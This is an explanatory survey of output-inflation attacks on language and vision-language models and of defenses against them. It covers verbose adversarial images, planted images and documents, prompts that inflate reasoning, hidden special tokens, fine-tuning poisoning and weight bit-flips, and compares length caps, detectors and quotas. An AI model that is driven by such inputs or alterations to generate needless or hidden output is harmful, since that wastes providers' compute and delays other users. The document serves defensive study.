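# Defenses against output-inflation attacks on language and vision-language models

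## How generated text costs compute, and how attackers inflate it

Output inflation is an attack on the availability of an AI service. An attacker causes a language model, or a vision-language model (which also takes pictures), to generate many more tokens than a request calls for, so that somebody else bears the extra computing time, expense or delay. A token is the unit of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and generates. The answer may be fine apart from its length. Researchers also call this an "energy-latency attack" or "resource consumption attack", and they trace the idea to the sponge examples of 2021, inputs that raised the energy a neural network used for each prediction. Operators can respond with caps on length, detectors for repetitive text, rules that end generation early, filters on prompts and images, and per-user quotas.

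### From request to answer

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the server picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. Generation ends when the model produces the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of an answer, or when the answer reaches the output-length cap, the server's limit on the tokens generated for one request. The probability of stopping at each step depends on the input, and output-inflation attacks exploit this dependence.

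The server first processes the entire prompt in parallel (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decoding), with a separate pass through the model for each token. To avoid repeating earlier work, it keeps intermediate results in a key-value cache, a region of GPU memory that grows with each token and stays occupied until the request finishes. Every decoding step has to read this cache, so memory traffic usually limits decoding speed more than arithmetic does.

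A GPU working on a single request would waste most of its capacity, so servers process many at once. With static batching, the simplest scheme, the server starts a group of requests together and admits no new ones until the longest has finished, so one very long answer delays all the others. Modern serving software such as the open-source vLLM uses continuous batching, which updates the group after each decoding step. A short request can then enter and finish while a long one is still running.

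### What a long answer costs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, give a first-order formula for what one request costs the provider:

C ≈ κ(L_in + L_reasoning + L_out)

L_in is the number of tokens in the prompt, and L_out is the number in the final answer. L_reasoning is the number of reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working towards an answer. The user often doesn't see these tokens, but the server still computes them. κ is the effective cost per token, covering GPU time, memory and energy.

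With a 100-token prompt and no reasoning, a 300-token answer uses 400κ of compute and a 3,000-token answer uses 3,100κ. The amplification factor is the output length or compute under attack divided by the same quantity for ordinary requests, so here it is 10 by length and 7.75 by compute. With a 5,000-token prompt, the same tenfold increase in length raises compute by only about half. An amplification factor is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which quantity it compares. The output-length cap also limits how large the factor can get.

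Among other simplifications, the formula prices input and output tokens alike, but providers commonly charge more for output. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses example prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the inflated answer to the 5,000-token prompt costs about 2.4 times as much as the ordinary one, compared with 1.5 times under the formula.

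The estimate is also linear, but real costs grow faster than that as outputs get longer. Liu and colleagues give a fuller expression, in which generating L_gen tokens (reasoning and answer together) costs on the order of L_gen·L_in·d + L_gen²·d + L_gen·d², where d is the width of the model's internal vectors. The squared term comes from attention, which relates each new token to all the earlier ones. Up to constants, it equals the last term when the generated text is about d tokens long, which is several thousand in models with billions of parameters. For shorter outputs, the linear estimate is accurate enough. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, found that energy and response time both rose roughly linearly with output length, which they capped at 512 tokens by default.

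Of the resources omitted, memory matters most to other users. Leaving the prompt aside, an answer ten times as long fills about ten times as much cache by its end and takes about ten times as long to finish, so it uses roughly a hundred times as much memory-time.

### How one long answer delays other users

Continuous batching removes much of the old problem. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, under vLLM on one 48 GB GPU and made half to three quarters of the requests adversarial. For ordinary users, the time to first token (the wait before the answer begins) rose by only about 3 to 5.7%. The time per output token rose by about 7%, because all requests in a batch share the same memory bandwidth. They conclude that most attacks on output length slow down the attacker's own request but have little effect on other users' requests.

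That holds while the server has cache memory to spare. Once the cache fills, new requests queue, or the server evicts a running request and later repeats or reloads its work. An attack that Wang and colleagues designed to keep the cache full raised the mean time to first token on the same model from 0.15 to 11.05 seconds.

Their own comparisons, however, show less of a contrast between the two kinds of attack. LoopLLM, an older attack that lengthens outputs without regard to the server's state, raised the mean wait to 1.80 seconds. Another such attack, ExtendAttack, raised it from 0.08 to 13.29 seconds on a reasoning model of similar size. A third, Engorgio, sent 4,613 requests to Qwen3-8B and did not change the wait. Long answers can evidently cause a queue even when the attack doesn't target scheduling, provided enough of them occupy the cache at once.

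### Who sends the request, and who pays

Some attackers send the requests themselves. Liu and colleagues assume an attacker with an ordinary subscription, which allows a set number of messages per period for a fixed fee, so the provider pays for the extra computation when answers are long. Free services have the same weakness, and Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, list business competitors and malicious users among those who might exploit it. The incentive mostly disappears when the provider charges by the token, because attackers pay for what they generate, but they may still want to slow down other customers.

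Other attackers plant an image or a document in someone else's request, which may happen through a web page, a code repository or an untrustworthy intermediary that passes requests on to the model. *Hidden Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who posts altered pictures on social media and image-sharing sites. People then submit the pictures to a model, or a retrieval system (software that fetches outside material and adds it to the prompt) picks them up. The attacker prepares the picture once, and every later use produces another inflated answer from a legitimate account. The developer of an application pays for the extra output if it buys tokens, and the provider pays if the user has a flat-fee plan. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a text-based attack, OverThink, which hides decoy problems in public content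 and made models use up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while still answering correctly.

*Hidden Tail* argues that a single malicious user consumes a negligible amount of a large provider's compute, and that planted images have greater reach. But when Liu and colleagues simulated a service with 10% malicious traffic and a 32,000-token cap on responses, the attackers used 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the throughput for everyone else. If the 10% counts requests, each malicious request must have used about sixteen times as much computing time as an ordinary one.

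These positions are compatible. A tenth of a large provider's traffic is far more than one account can send, so the subscriber needs many accounts. The planter also faces obstacles, since he has to get material into circulation. Zhang and colleagues assume full access to the target model's weights, and Gu and colleagues point out that a planted document has no effect unless the retrieval system accepts it and ranks it high enough to fetch.

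Output-inflation attacks can run up the bill, delay other users and waste energy, but they don't always do all three. On a half-empty server, an attacker who pays a flat fee raises the provider's bill and electricity use, but other customers notice almost nothing. When the server is full and the provider charges by the token, the provider may even earn money from the attack while its other customers wait longer. Both cases waste energy. A planted attack also delays the victim's own answer, which is an annoyance in a chat window and, as Miao and colleagues note, a safety matter for a robot or vehicle that depends on the model.

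### What the inflated text looks like

A defender watching the server sees four broad kinds of output. The crudest is the verbatim loop, in which the model repeats a word, phrase or passage until something external stops it. Gu and colleagues report that outputs under the LoopLLM attack reached more than 90% of the permitted length, against about 20% for attacks that only try to postpone the end-of-sequence token. Loops are easy to spot, but an attack that causes them on one model may not do so on another. In *ChronoPatch*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the share of four-token sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones. Under the same image attack, this share rose from 8% to 66% on InternVL3 but only from 0.4% to 2.9% on LLaVA.

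Fluent but needless text is harder to recognise because any one paragraph may look acceptable. The model elaborates, restates or describes things nobody asked about.

In attacks on reasoning models, the extra tokens are in the reasoning rather than the answer. The prompts of Liu and colleagues induced an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens across the models tested, six to seven times as many as ordinary queries, and nearly all the prompts passed the detectors they tried. They also report a ratio of 286.7, but that divides the output length by the length of the attacker's short prompt, so it is not an amplification factor in the sense used here. The attack of Miao and colleagues makes a model repeatedly question and recheck its work, which lengthened responses by up to 31.5 times on a set of school mathematics problems.

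Attackers can also inflate output with text that the user never sees. The images in *Hidden Tail* make a model answer the question normally and then emit a long run of special tokens, control symbols that serving software usually strips out before display. On Qwen2.5-VL, the mean output grew from 80 to 1,543 tokens, a factor of 19.2, while the visible part grew only from 79 to 160. The user sees a plausible answer and a delay of about 49 seconds instead of three.

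*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the attacks differently, into "overthinking", where the text stays relevant and would still end normally, and "unbounded drift", where the model has lost the task or the ability to stop. This division helps explain causes but is less useful to defenders, because it puts invisible tokens under overthinking even though they form a clear loop on the server. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (2026) separates excessive reflection from persistent word-for-word looping within reasoning, so a long reasoning trace may belong with either the fluent text or the loops.

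### Verbose images and what followed

A verbose image is a picture with small adversarial changes that make a vision-language model produce very long output. Gao and colleagues (2024) changed each colour value by at most 8 steps on the usual 256-step scale, so the picture looked much the same to a person. The changes made the end-of-sequence token less likely throughout the answer. They also made the tokens less predictable and more varied, which steered the model away from the short caption it would otherwise have completed. Random noise had almost no effect on length, so an attacker has to compute the changes specifically to lengthen the output. The main experiments did this with full access to the model.

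Across four models, outputs were on average 7.87 times as long as for the original pictures on the MS-COCO dataset and 8.56 times as long on ImageNet. The individual results on MS-COCO vary enormously:

| Model | Tokens, original image | Tokens, verbose image | Length factor | Energy per answer (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.0 | 318.7 | 31.8 | 9.5 → 406.7 |
| BLIP-2 | 8.8 | 226.7 | 25.7 | 16.1 → 321.6 |
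| InstructBLIP | 63.8 | 140.4 | 2.2 | 151.8 → 316.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.3 | 321.4 | 7.1 | 329.5 → 2,113.3 |

The headline figure is the ratio of the two average lengths. The largest ratios come from models whose normal caption was about ten tokens long. No average in the table exceeds 322 tokens, which is a short answer for a current assistant. Much of the added text was also untrue. With BLIP, the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the picture rose from 11% to 80%.

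Later attacks removed some of the limitations. *An Image Is Worth Ten Thousand Words* (2025) argues that making the end-of-sequence token less likely does not guarantee a longer answer, since each token depends on those already generated. Its attack therefore targets length directly. Gu and colleagues report that this attack produced more than 10,000 tokens from a single query. *Hidden Tail* added images that work with any question. An attacker who plants an image needs this because he cannot know what question will accompany it.

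*ChronoPatch* needed no inside knowledge of the model, only the length of its finished answers. With changes confined to 5% of the picture, it more than quadrupled mean output on InternVL3, to 1,022 tokens under a cap of 1,024. On commercial services, it increased output by 81.5% for ChatGPT-5, 42.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 37.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These increases are far smaller than the 2024 multiples, but they come from deployed systems. Response time on the Claude service rose to 2.29 times normal, more than the extra length would explain, but Xing and colleagues measured it from the client's side, so it includes network and queueing delays. They also tested verbose images and got much weaker results than Gao and colleagues had, but the two sets of figures aren't comparable because Xing and colleagues restricted the changes to the same 5% of the picture.

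### Why limits on request rates miss the attack

A classical denial-of-service attack needs volume, so defenses can detect it by counting the requests from each address and measuring their size. Output inflation instead increases the computation each request requires. Gu and colleagues compare it to older attacks on algorithms, in which one well-chosen input of ordinary size triggers a program's slowest execution path.

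A message quota doesn't account for how much text each request generates. One hundred ordinary queries to the models in *ReasoningBomb* would generate roughly 300,000 tokens, while one hundred of the attack prompts would generate almost 1.9 million, but each set would count as 100 messages. In the cheapest of the cache-filling runs by Wang and colleagues, 73 requests costing $0.42 in tokens raised the mean time to first token on a single-GPU server from 0.15 to 35.95 seconds. Attacks that use a planted image are even harder to detect by counting messages, because the requests come from ordinary users at their usual pace.

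## Telling an inflated answer from a legitimately long one

An operator who counts generated tokens instead of messages can see which requests are expensive but not which are attacks, because a chapter of a novel and an attacker's filler can be equally long. Choosing a defense is easier if the operator treats long, degenerate, needless and inflated as four separate properties of an answer.

### Four properties

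An answer is long if its token count, L, exceeds a threshold the operator chooses, such as the length that 99% of ordinary answers stay under. It is degenerate if it has collapsed into loops or near-repetition. Its needless part is L − L*, where L* is the length of a complete, competent answer to the request. It is inflated if L is many times L* because somebody designed the input to cause expense or delay.

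A program can count L exactly and measure repetition fairly well, but it can only estimate L*, and reasonable people would disagree about the right value. The purpose behind a request isn't in the text, so software can only infer it from the other properties or from the account's behaviour.

### Hard cases

A user might ask for a full code file of 2,000 lines, averaging 40 characters each. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a token as about four characters, so the file needs roughly 20,000 tokens. All of them are needed, because a program without its last function may not run. Code also contains repetition that a loop detector can mistake for degeneration.

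The text of a 100-page scanned document, at 300 words per page, comes to 37,500 to 50,000 tokens at Google's rate of 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens. L* is unusually easy to estimate here because the document determines it. An operator can compare the transcription's length with the number of pages and treat a 200,000-token transcription as suspicious. However, the scan is also an image, so it may itself contain adversarial changes.

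Each row of a large repetitive table, such as a price list, may differ from the previous one by a single figure. That figure is the information the user wanted, but the table still looks degenerate by most measures of repeated phrases. The output of a model that gets stuck and copies the same row 500 times can have a similar score.

Nobody knows L* for a difficult proof beforehand. A model may try four approaches, abandon three and check the fourth twice. The abandoned attempts look needless in hindsight, but no one could have known in advance which to skip. An attack that makes a model recheck its work repeatedly produces similar text.

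A request for 10,000 numbered lines is the hardest case to classify. A software tester may want the lines as dummy data, while an attacker will discard them, but both can send the same words and receive the same text. The attacker's request is not strictly output inflation, because the answer is no longer than the request calls for, but it costs the provider just as much. A defense that limits cost covers both requests, even when one based on detecting abnormal behaviour would miss them.

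Finally, a model can fall into a loop with no attacker present. The output is degenerate and needless, but not inflated. The server should still stop it, since further repetition benefits nobody. Intent matters only when the operator considers acting against the account, and here the user has done nothing wrong.

### Long answers from ordinary wording

*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) measured how much plainly worded requests can lengthen answers. The prompts contained no odd strings of characters and did not try to get round a model's rules. GPT-4o wrote more than 300 prompts for each of nine strategies, based on descriptions and examples. The researchers sent 100 prompts per strategy to nine models, four times each, and capped each answer at 5,000 new tokens. For comparison, they used 100 ordinary prompts from OASST2, a public collection of conversations with assistants.

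| Strategy | What the request asks for | Effect on length | Refusals, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit forced length | A stated, very large number of words or items | Often reaches 5,000 tokens | 10–82% |
| Tokenizer stress | Text that takes many tokens for its apparent size | Often reaches 5,000 tokens | 7–61% |
| Quote | A long public-domain text, word for word | Some very long answers | 5–81% |
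| Infinite generation | Writing with no stopping point | Some very long answers | 1–10% |
| Recursive details | A list with layers of detail under each item | Some very long answers | 0–24% |
| Change forms | An existing text in another format | Moderate increase | 6–70% |
| Implicit large enumeration | Every member of a vast set | Moderate increase | 45–93% |
| Roleplay simulation | An extended scene between characters | Moderate increase | 0–1% |
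| Stepwise explanation | Every step of a procedure | Moderate increase | 0–10% |

Most strategies pushed many answers past 1,000 tokens on most models. The 3,000-token mark separated the strong strategies from the moderate ones, and explicit forced length and tokenizer stress were the most effective at reaching 5,000. According to an unsigned online summary of *BenchOverflow*, whose figures may be inexact, 63% of GPT-5's answers, 69% of Claude Sonnet's and about 40% of LLaMA-3.2-3B's reached 5,000 tokens under explicit forced length. The summary also reports that 75.5% of GPT-5's answers passed 3,000 tokens under tokenizer stress.

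Feiglin and colleagues also write that answers to ordinary prompts rarely exceeded any of the three marks, but their own averages for GPT-5 contradict this at the 1,000-token mark. GPT-5's ordinary answers averaged 1,933 tokens. If a share p of them exceeded 1,000 tokens, the average could be at most 1,000(1 − p) + 5,000p, so p must be at least 23%. The token count comes from the provider and may include hidden reasoning tokens. Claude Sonnet averaged 310 tokens on the same prompts, so a threshold that suits one model would be badly wrong for the other.

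Refusing did not reliably keep answers short. Several models, including GPT-5, produced close to 5,000 tokens in answers that the classifier marked as refusals. This may be partly because the classifier also counted answers that did only some of the task as refusals. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-8B and both LLaMA models, answers to the same prompt also sometimes differed in length by more than 1,000 tokens between runs, so a single long answer is weak evidence that the sender is an attacker.

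These attacks work with ordinary wording, so an attacker needs neither technical skill nor access to a model's weights. A filter that looks for strange text won't catch the prompts, and one that blocks requests for long output would also block a teacher who wants a thousand quiz questions. Many of these prompts, like the 10,000-line case, ask for a long answer and get one. Feiglin and colleagues count excess in absolute tokens, so their results measure how readily models write at length when told to, and only partly how often models write more than a request calls for.

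A model wrote the experiment's prompts on instruction, so the results don't measure how often real users send such requests. The experiment also limited answers to 5,000 tokens, so we can't know how long they would otherwise have become.

### A reminder to be concise

Feiglin and colleagues tested a defense that adds one fixed sentence to every prompt, requesting a concise and precise response. It shortened answers most where length depended on style or scope, as in roleplay and infinite generation, and least under tokenizer stress. It also reduced the number of responses that began with an apology that the full answer would be too long, offered a short version, and then ran to several thousand tokens. GPT-5 still produced some long outputs. The paper's two abstracts differ on how widely the defense worked. According to one, it reduced very long answers for all strategies on most models,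 but the abstract in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* reports this for "several strategies".

The researchers also tried the reminder on the ordinary prompts, with GPT-5-mini judging whether each response fully answered the request:

| Model | Mean tokens, without → with reminder | Fully answered, without → with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 → 1,365 | 93.2% → 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310 → 112 | 90.2% → 76.8% |
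| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 → 51 | 93.2% → 54.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,301 → 152 | 85.8% → 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 796 → 108 | 88.5% → 54.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 465 → 150 | 62.5% → 47.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 453 → 146 | 62.0% → 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 454 → 148 | 64.0% → 53.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 950 → 70 | 78.2% → 32.8% |

GPT-5's answers did not drop in quality, but they shrank by only 29%. Every model whose answers shrank by more than half gave fewer full answers. Most of the lost full answers became partial answers rather than failures, which suggests that the models dropped supporting detail. The scores are rough because the judge's instructions, as printed in the appendix, include the response but not the user's question, but the researchers checked 100 of the judgments by hand and found high agreement.

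An operator who adds the reminder to every request imposes these losses on all users to restrain a few. The reminder also doesn't guarantee a limit on output length, because a model can ignore it.

### How much length people need

Providers have been raising their output limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a maximum of 128,000 output tokens. Anthropic lists the same maximum for Claude Opus 5, twice the 64,000 of Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. Opus 5 can produce up to 300,000 tokens through Anthropic's Batch API, a service for jobs that can wait. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* lists 384,000 for V4.1 Flash and V4 Pro, while Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists 65,536. At OpenAI's price of $50 per million output tokens, a 128,000-token answer costs the customer $6.40.

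These limits also restrict how long the answers can be in some of the hard cases. A model writing 10,000 numbered lines within 128,000 tokens has an average of 12.8 tokens per line, including the number. A limit of 65,536 tokens leaves six or seven per line, which is hardly enough for a short phrase.

Actual use is far below the limits providers set. Qwen's *Adaptive Output Token Escalation Design*, a design note for the coding assistant Qwen Code, reports that 99% of responses are under 5,000 tokens and that a default cap of 8,000 cuts off fewer than 1%. The note doesn't describe the sample. Each response is also a single call to the model, and a long programming job may take dozens of calls, so the figure understates the total text a user needs. Reasoning models write more. The ordinary queries that Liu and colleagues used for comparison led to about 3,000 generated tokens each.

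Evidence about the remaining 1% is mostly anecdotal. In a support thread titled *Gemini 2.5 pro preview output token cutoff*, a user of the coding assistant Cody complains that every long script gets cut off. According to the reply, Cody allows 4,000 output tokens, partly because of cost, although the underlying model could produce 64,000. On Google's forum, a developer in *Clarification on Gemini Output Limit (8192 tokens) for API Access* needs to generate documents of more than 20,000 tokens. Another developer there, in *Gemini 3 output limited to ~4k tokens instead of 65k*, can't get a project specification longer than about 3,000 tokens from a model with a documented limit of about 65,000.

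People who want long texts already struggle to get them, and a defense that discourages length makes this worse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues report in *LIFEBENCH* that models asked for long texts, such as a 10,000-word novel, often write far too little, stop early or refuse. A novel of that length needs between 12,500 and 16,700 tokens at Google's rate. That is well within the maximums that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google list for the models named above, but exceeds Cody's limit of 4,000.

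### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are attacks. Its detector flags 95% of attacks (its recall) and 1% of legitimate requests (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 950 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate requests. Of the 10,940 requests flagged, only 8.7% are attacks.

In general, if π is the share of attacks in the traffic, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

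πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Raising recall to 100% would increase the share of flags that are right to only 9.1%. Lowering the false-positive rate, f, helps far more. Half of the flags would be right if f fell to about 0.095%, and nine in ten would be right if it fell to about 0.011%, or roughly one wrongly flagged request in every 9,500 legitimate ones.

The share of traffic that is malicious matters just as much. Liu and colleagues simulated a service with 10% malicious traffic, where about 91% of the same detector's flags would be correct. An operator can therefore trust a flag when attacks are common, even though it would mean little when they are rare.

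A second detector would help, but probably less than it would if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. With independent mistakes and the same error rates, 90% of the requests that both detectors flagged would be attacks. However, a long price list can trip both a length threshold and a repetition detector for the same underlying reason.

A length threshold would also flag some legitimate users far more often than others. If Qwen's figure held for this service, up to 10,000 of the million answers would exceed 5,000 tokens, so a threshold at that point would have a false-positive rate of about 1%. A person who transcribes documents for a living might trigger it every day, while most users never would.

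### What to do with a flagged request

In this example, the detector flags about 10.5 legitimate requests for every attack. Acting on flags is therefore worthwhile only if acting on one attack prevents more than about 10.5 times the average harm that the same action does to a legitimate user. This depends mostly on how severe and how reversible the action is.

Truncation immediately limits the compute a request uses. A story missing its end is still mostly intact, but half a code file or a proof without its last step may be useless. Qwen Code rejects a file edit that is still incomplete after its retries and prompts the model to write the file in smaller parts. Truncation can also waste compute, because people ask again. Qwen Code automatically discards an answer cut off at 8,000 tokens and starts over with a higher limit, so an answer that needs 20,000 tokens uses 28,000 in total.

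Slowing a request preserves the whole answer, so a wrongly flagged user loses only time. The delay hardly matters for an overnight job, but in a live conversation it may be as bad as a refusal. A request slowed to half speed during generation also occupies its key-value cache for twice as long, which hurts other users if memory is scarce. Delaying the start avoids this, but the server then has to predict the answer's length before generating any of it.

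A server can pause at, say, 10,000 tokens, report the count and ask the user whether to continue, which takes a person a few seconds to answer. Someone who wanted a transcription will agree, while someone who wanted a caption for a picture planted by an attacker will decline. The server needs to report the count because some attacks add text that the user never sees. Confirmation does little against attackers who send their own requests, because their software can agree every time. It also breaks legitimate programs that run unattended, unless their developers can give permission in advance.

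Banning does the most harm because it also blocks the customer's later requests. If every flag in the example belonged to a different account, the operator would ban 9,990 innocent customers along with 950 accounts that sent attacks. Some of those 950 might belong to innocent customers too, because a victim can unknowingly send an image that an attacker planted. Requiring several flags before a ban protects customers who were flagged once by chance, but not the transcriber, whose work sets off the same false alarm each time. A ban therefore needs evidence of intent beyond the answer itself, such as many new accounts sending near-identical requests.

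## Caps on output length

With a cap on output length, the server counts the tokens it generates for each request and stops at a fixed number, B, regardless of who sent the request or what the text looks like. It therefore doesn't need to determine whether a long answer is an attack.

### Where a cap can sit

Serving systems commonly let the client set a maximum output length for each request. The developer of a captioning tool can set this limit low, since no caption needs 5,000 tokens. This reduces the damage when a user submits an image that an attacker has planted. It doesn't restrain attackers who send their own requests, because they choose the limit themselves. The server's own maximum still limits them, because no client can raise it.

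The context window is the number of tokens a model can handle at once, counting both prompt and answer. It eventually stops every request, but it is a poor defense by itself because a model that can write 128,000 tokens must have a window at least that large.

Reasoning tokens need a limit too. A cap on the visible answer limits L_out in the first-order cost formula but not L_reasoning. If the server counts reasoning towards the same cap, a model that reaches the cap while still reasoning returns no answer. With a separate reasoning budget, the server can end the reasoning and leave room for an answer, though the answer may be worse.

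An agent is a program that lets a model call tools and act on the results over many steps. A limit on each call to the model does not limit the total output across those steps, so the operator also needs a limit on the whole task.

### Entry caps and exit caps

Gu and colleagues distinguish admission caps, which limit the work entering a stage of computation, from emission caps, which limit the results leaving it. Their main example comes from object detection, where the software proposes many candidate boxes, then compares them to remove duplicates. In one test, lowering the maximum number of final detections from 300 to 10 reduced the number of boxes reported under attack from 152–300 to 6–8. But the software applied this limit after making the comparisons, so the result doesn't show that it did any less work. An admission cap would have limited the candidates before the comparisons began.

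Decoding takes one pass through the model for each output token, so a cap of B tokens also limits decoding to B passes.

An output cap does little to limit prefill computation, because the server processes the entire prompt before generating the first output token. Even with a cap of one output token, the server would still do almost all the computation needed to read a 100,000-token prompt. To bound that computation, the operator also needs to cap prompt length. With a prompt limit of A tokens and an output cap of B tokens that includes reasoning, the first-order formula bounds the computation for one request at κ(A + B).

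### The ceiling on amplification

Suppose ordinary answers average L tokens. No answer under attack can be longer than B, so the average answer under attack can't be either, and

amplification factor by length ≤ B / L.

The operator has to measure L with the cap in place, since the cap shortens some ordinary answers too.

For an image captioner whose answers average 50 tokens, a cap of 1,024 tokens limits the amplification of output length to about 20.5 times, and a cap of 128 limits it to about 2.6 times, however strong the attack is. The ceilings on compute amplification are lower because the server has to process the image even without an attack. If the image and question take up 500 tokens, the first-order formula gives compute ceilings of 2.8 and 1.1, though weighting output tokens more heavily than input tokens would raise both.

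An open-ended assistant is harder to protect with a cap. If its answers average 500 tokens, a cap of 8,000 tokens lets an attack lengthen them by a factor of up to 16, and a cap of 128,000 by a factor of up to 256. Matching the captioner's factor of 2.6 would require a cap of about 1,280 tokens, which is too low for a long code file or a transcription.

How well a cap works depends on how much the lengths of legitimate answers vary. If an operator sets the cap B at the length that 99% of ordinary answers stay under, an attack can inflate an average answer by at most a factor of B divided by the average length. When most answers are about the same length, this ratio is small and the cap inconveniences almost nobody. When a few users need answers many times longer than average, the operator must either allow attackers outputs of that length too or cut those users' answers short.

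A cap also limits the load on the whole service. If a share p of requests is malicious and each of those produces output up to the cap, total output grows by a factor of 1 + p(B/L − 1), where B is the cap and L is the average length of a normal output. With 10% malicious requests, the factor is 2.5 for the assistant with a cap of 8,000 and about 1.16 for the captioner with a cap of 128.

### How the limit shapes a reported attack

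Published amplification factors depend partly on the output limit the researchers set. In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used access to models' weights to compute 32-token prompts that make the end-of-sequence token unlikely. They tested one model, Samantha, with two limits. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, sequences (including the prompt) averaged 944 tokens for attack prompts and 232 for ordinary ones. With a limit of 4,096, the averages were 3,952 and 314. The attack used 92% of the first limit and 96% of the second, so the amplification factor rose from 4.1 to 12.6 with the same model and method.

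The abstract reports outputs "roughly 2-13× longer" than normal. The top of that range comes from the 4,096-token run. With the limit at 1,024, no model in the main results exceeded a factor of 5.7. At the low end, LLaMA-2-7B had a factor of only 1.25, even though it ran to the limit every time under attack, because its normal sequences already averaged 819 tokens.

B/L is only an upper limit, and how close an attack gets to it depends on other settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the server picks each token. The main results for Samantha use a low temperature. When Dong and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.7, the average output length fell from 944 tokens to 406.

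Deployers often cap output at far more tokens than their task needs. Gu and colleagues cite a count of 1,455 public translation models, of which 1,370 had a maximum output of between 500 and 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation. Researchers who attack one of these models can report a large increase in output length that its operator could have prevented by lowering the cap.

### The tests on verbose images

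Gao and colleagues considered length limits as a defense against their own attack and called them infeasible. They argue that users want answers of very different lengths, so providers have to set generous limits, and a verbose image can push the output towards whatever limit applies. In their example, MiniGPT-4 used 10 tokens to describe a picture in one sentence and 223 to describe it in detail.

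An appendix to the same work contains evidence for a more favourable view, from tests of BLIP-2 on MS-COCO images with four different caps. Each ceiling below is the cap divided by the ordinary output length.

| Cap (tokens) | Ordinary image | Verbose image | Factor reached | Ceiling, B/L | Energy, verbose image (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 7.9 | 61.6 | 7.8 | 16.2 | 90.5 |
| 256 | 8.2 | 109.1 | 13.3 | 31.3 | 163.7 |
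| 512 | 8.8 | 226.7 | 25.7 | 58.0 | 321.6 |
| 1,024 | 8.2 | 417.7 | 51.1 | 125.2 | 586.4 |

Attacked outputs used between 41% and 48% of each cap, so their length grew almost in proportion to the cap. Lowering the cap from 1,024 to 128 tokens reduced the energy per attacked answer by 85%, while ordinary captions stayed at about eight tokens. In the 512-token runs, the standard deviation of ordinary caption lengths was 3.3 tokens. A cap of 32 tokens would therefore be about seven standard deviations above the average and would limit amplification to a factor of 3.6.

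A length limit looks quite feasible for a service that only writes short captions. The objection is much stronger for a general assistant, where a cap of 128 tokens would cut MiniGPT-4's detailed description nearly in half.

Choosing a cap requires knowing how much answer lengths vary, as well as their average. InstructBLIP's ordinary answers averaged 64 tokens with a standard deviation of 20, so a 128-token cap would probably truncate few of them. MiniGPT-4's answers averaged 45 tokens, but their standard deviation was 48, so the same cap would probably truncate more of them.

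### Poisoned and altered models

Some attackers change the model instead of the input. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (2024), the attacker contributes harmful examples to the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Afterwards, outputs for certain requests involving repetition reached the maximum of 16,384 tokens, compared with 536.6 before. Gu and colleagues report that poisoning less than 1% of the data was enough and that the effect persisted after later safety training.

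*BitHydra* (2025) describes an attack that alters stored weights to make the end-of-sequence token unlikely for every user. Gu and colleagues report that changing one to four bits was enough in ten models. The *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) targets mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their internal components. It aims to raise the bills of customers who pay by the token while keeping the text coherent.

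A cap on output length works even if an attacker has poisoned the training data or altered the model's weights, because the serving software counts the tokens independently of the model. Filters on prompts or images may miss these attacks, since the requests can be ordinary. The cap fails only if the attacker can also tamper with the serving software or its settings. Customers can limit their own bills by setting the request parameter that caps output length.

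A capped service can still be overwhelmed. When altered weights affect everyone, p in the load formula is 1 and total output can rise by a factor of B/L. The assistant that averages 500 tokens with a cap of 8,000 could produce 16 times its normal output, and if the operator bought capacity for average use, requests would start to queue almost immediately. The operator would notice, since nearly every answer would end at the cap. Poisoning that affects only certain requests is harder to spot. Stopping the extra output requires repairing the model, and *BitHydra* recommends monitoring the integrity of the weights.

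### How strong each guarantee is

Other methods also shorten output, but most of them don't enforce a maximum. Gu and colleagues rank the controls on reasoning cost by the strength of their guarantees:

| Control | Example | Guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard runtime limit | Token cap enforced by the server | No request exceeds the limit | Truncates legitimate long answers |
| Statistical stopping rule | Conformal Thinking | A bound on risk, under stated assumptions | Attack traffic may violate the assumptions |
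| Learned length control | CoT-Valve | None; shorter reasoning in tests | An unusual input may still produce long reasoning |
| Prompt request for brevity | TALE, Concise CoT | None | The model may ignore it, or the client may remove it |

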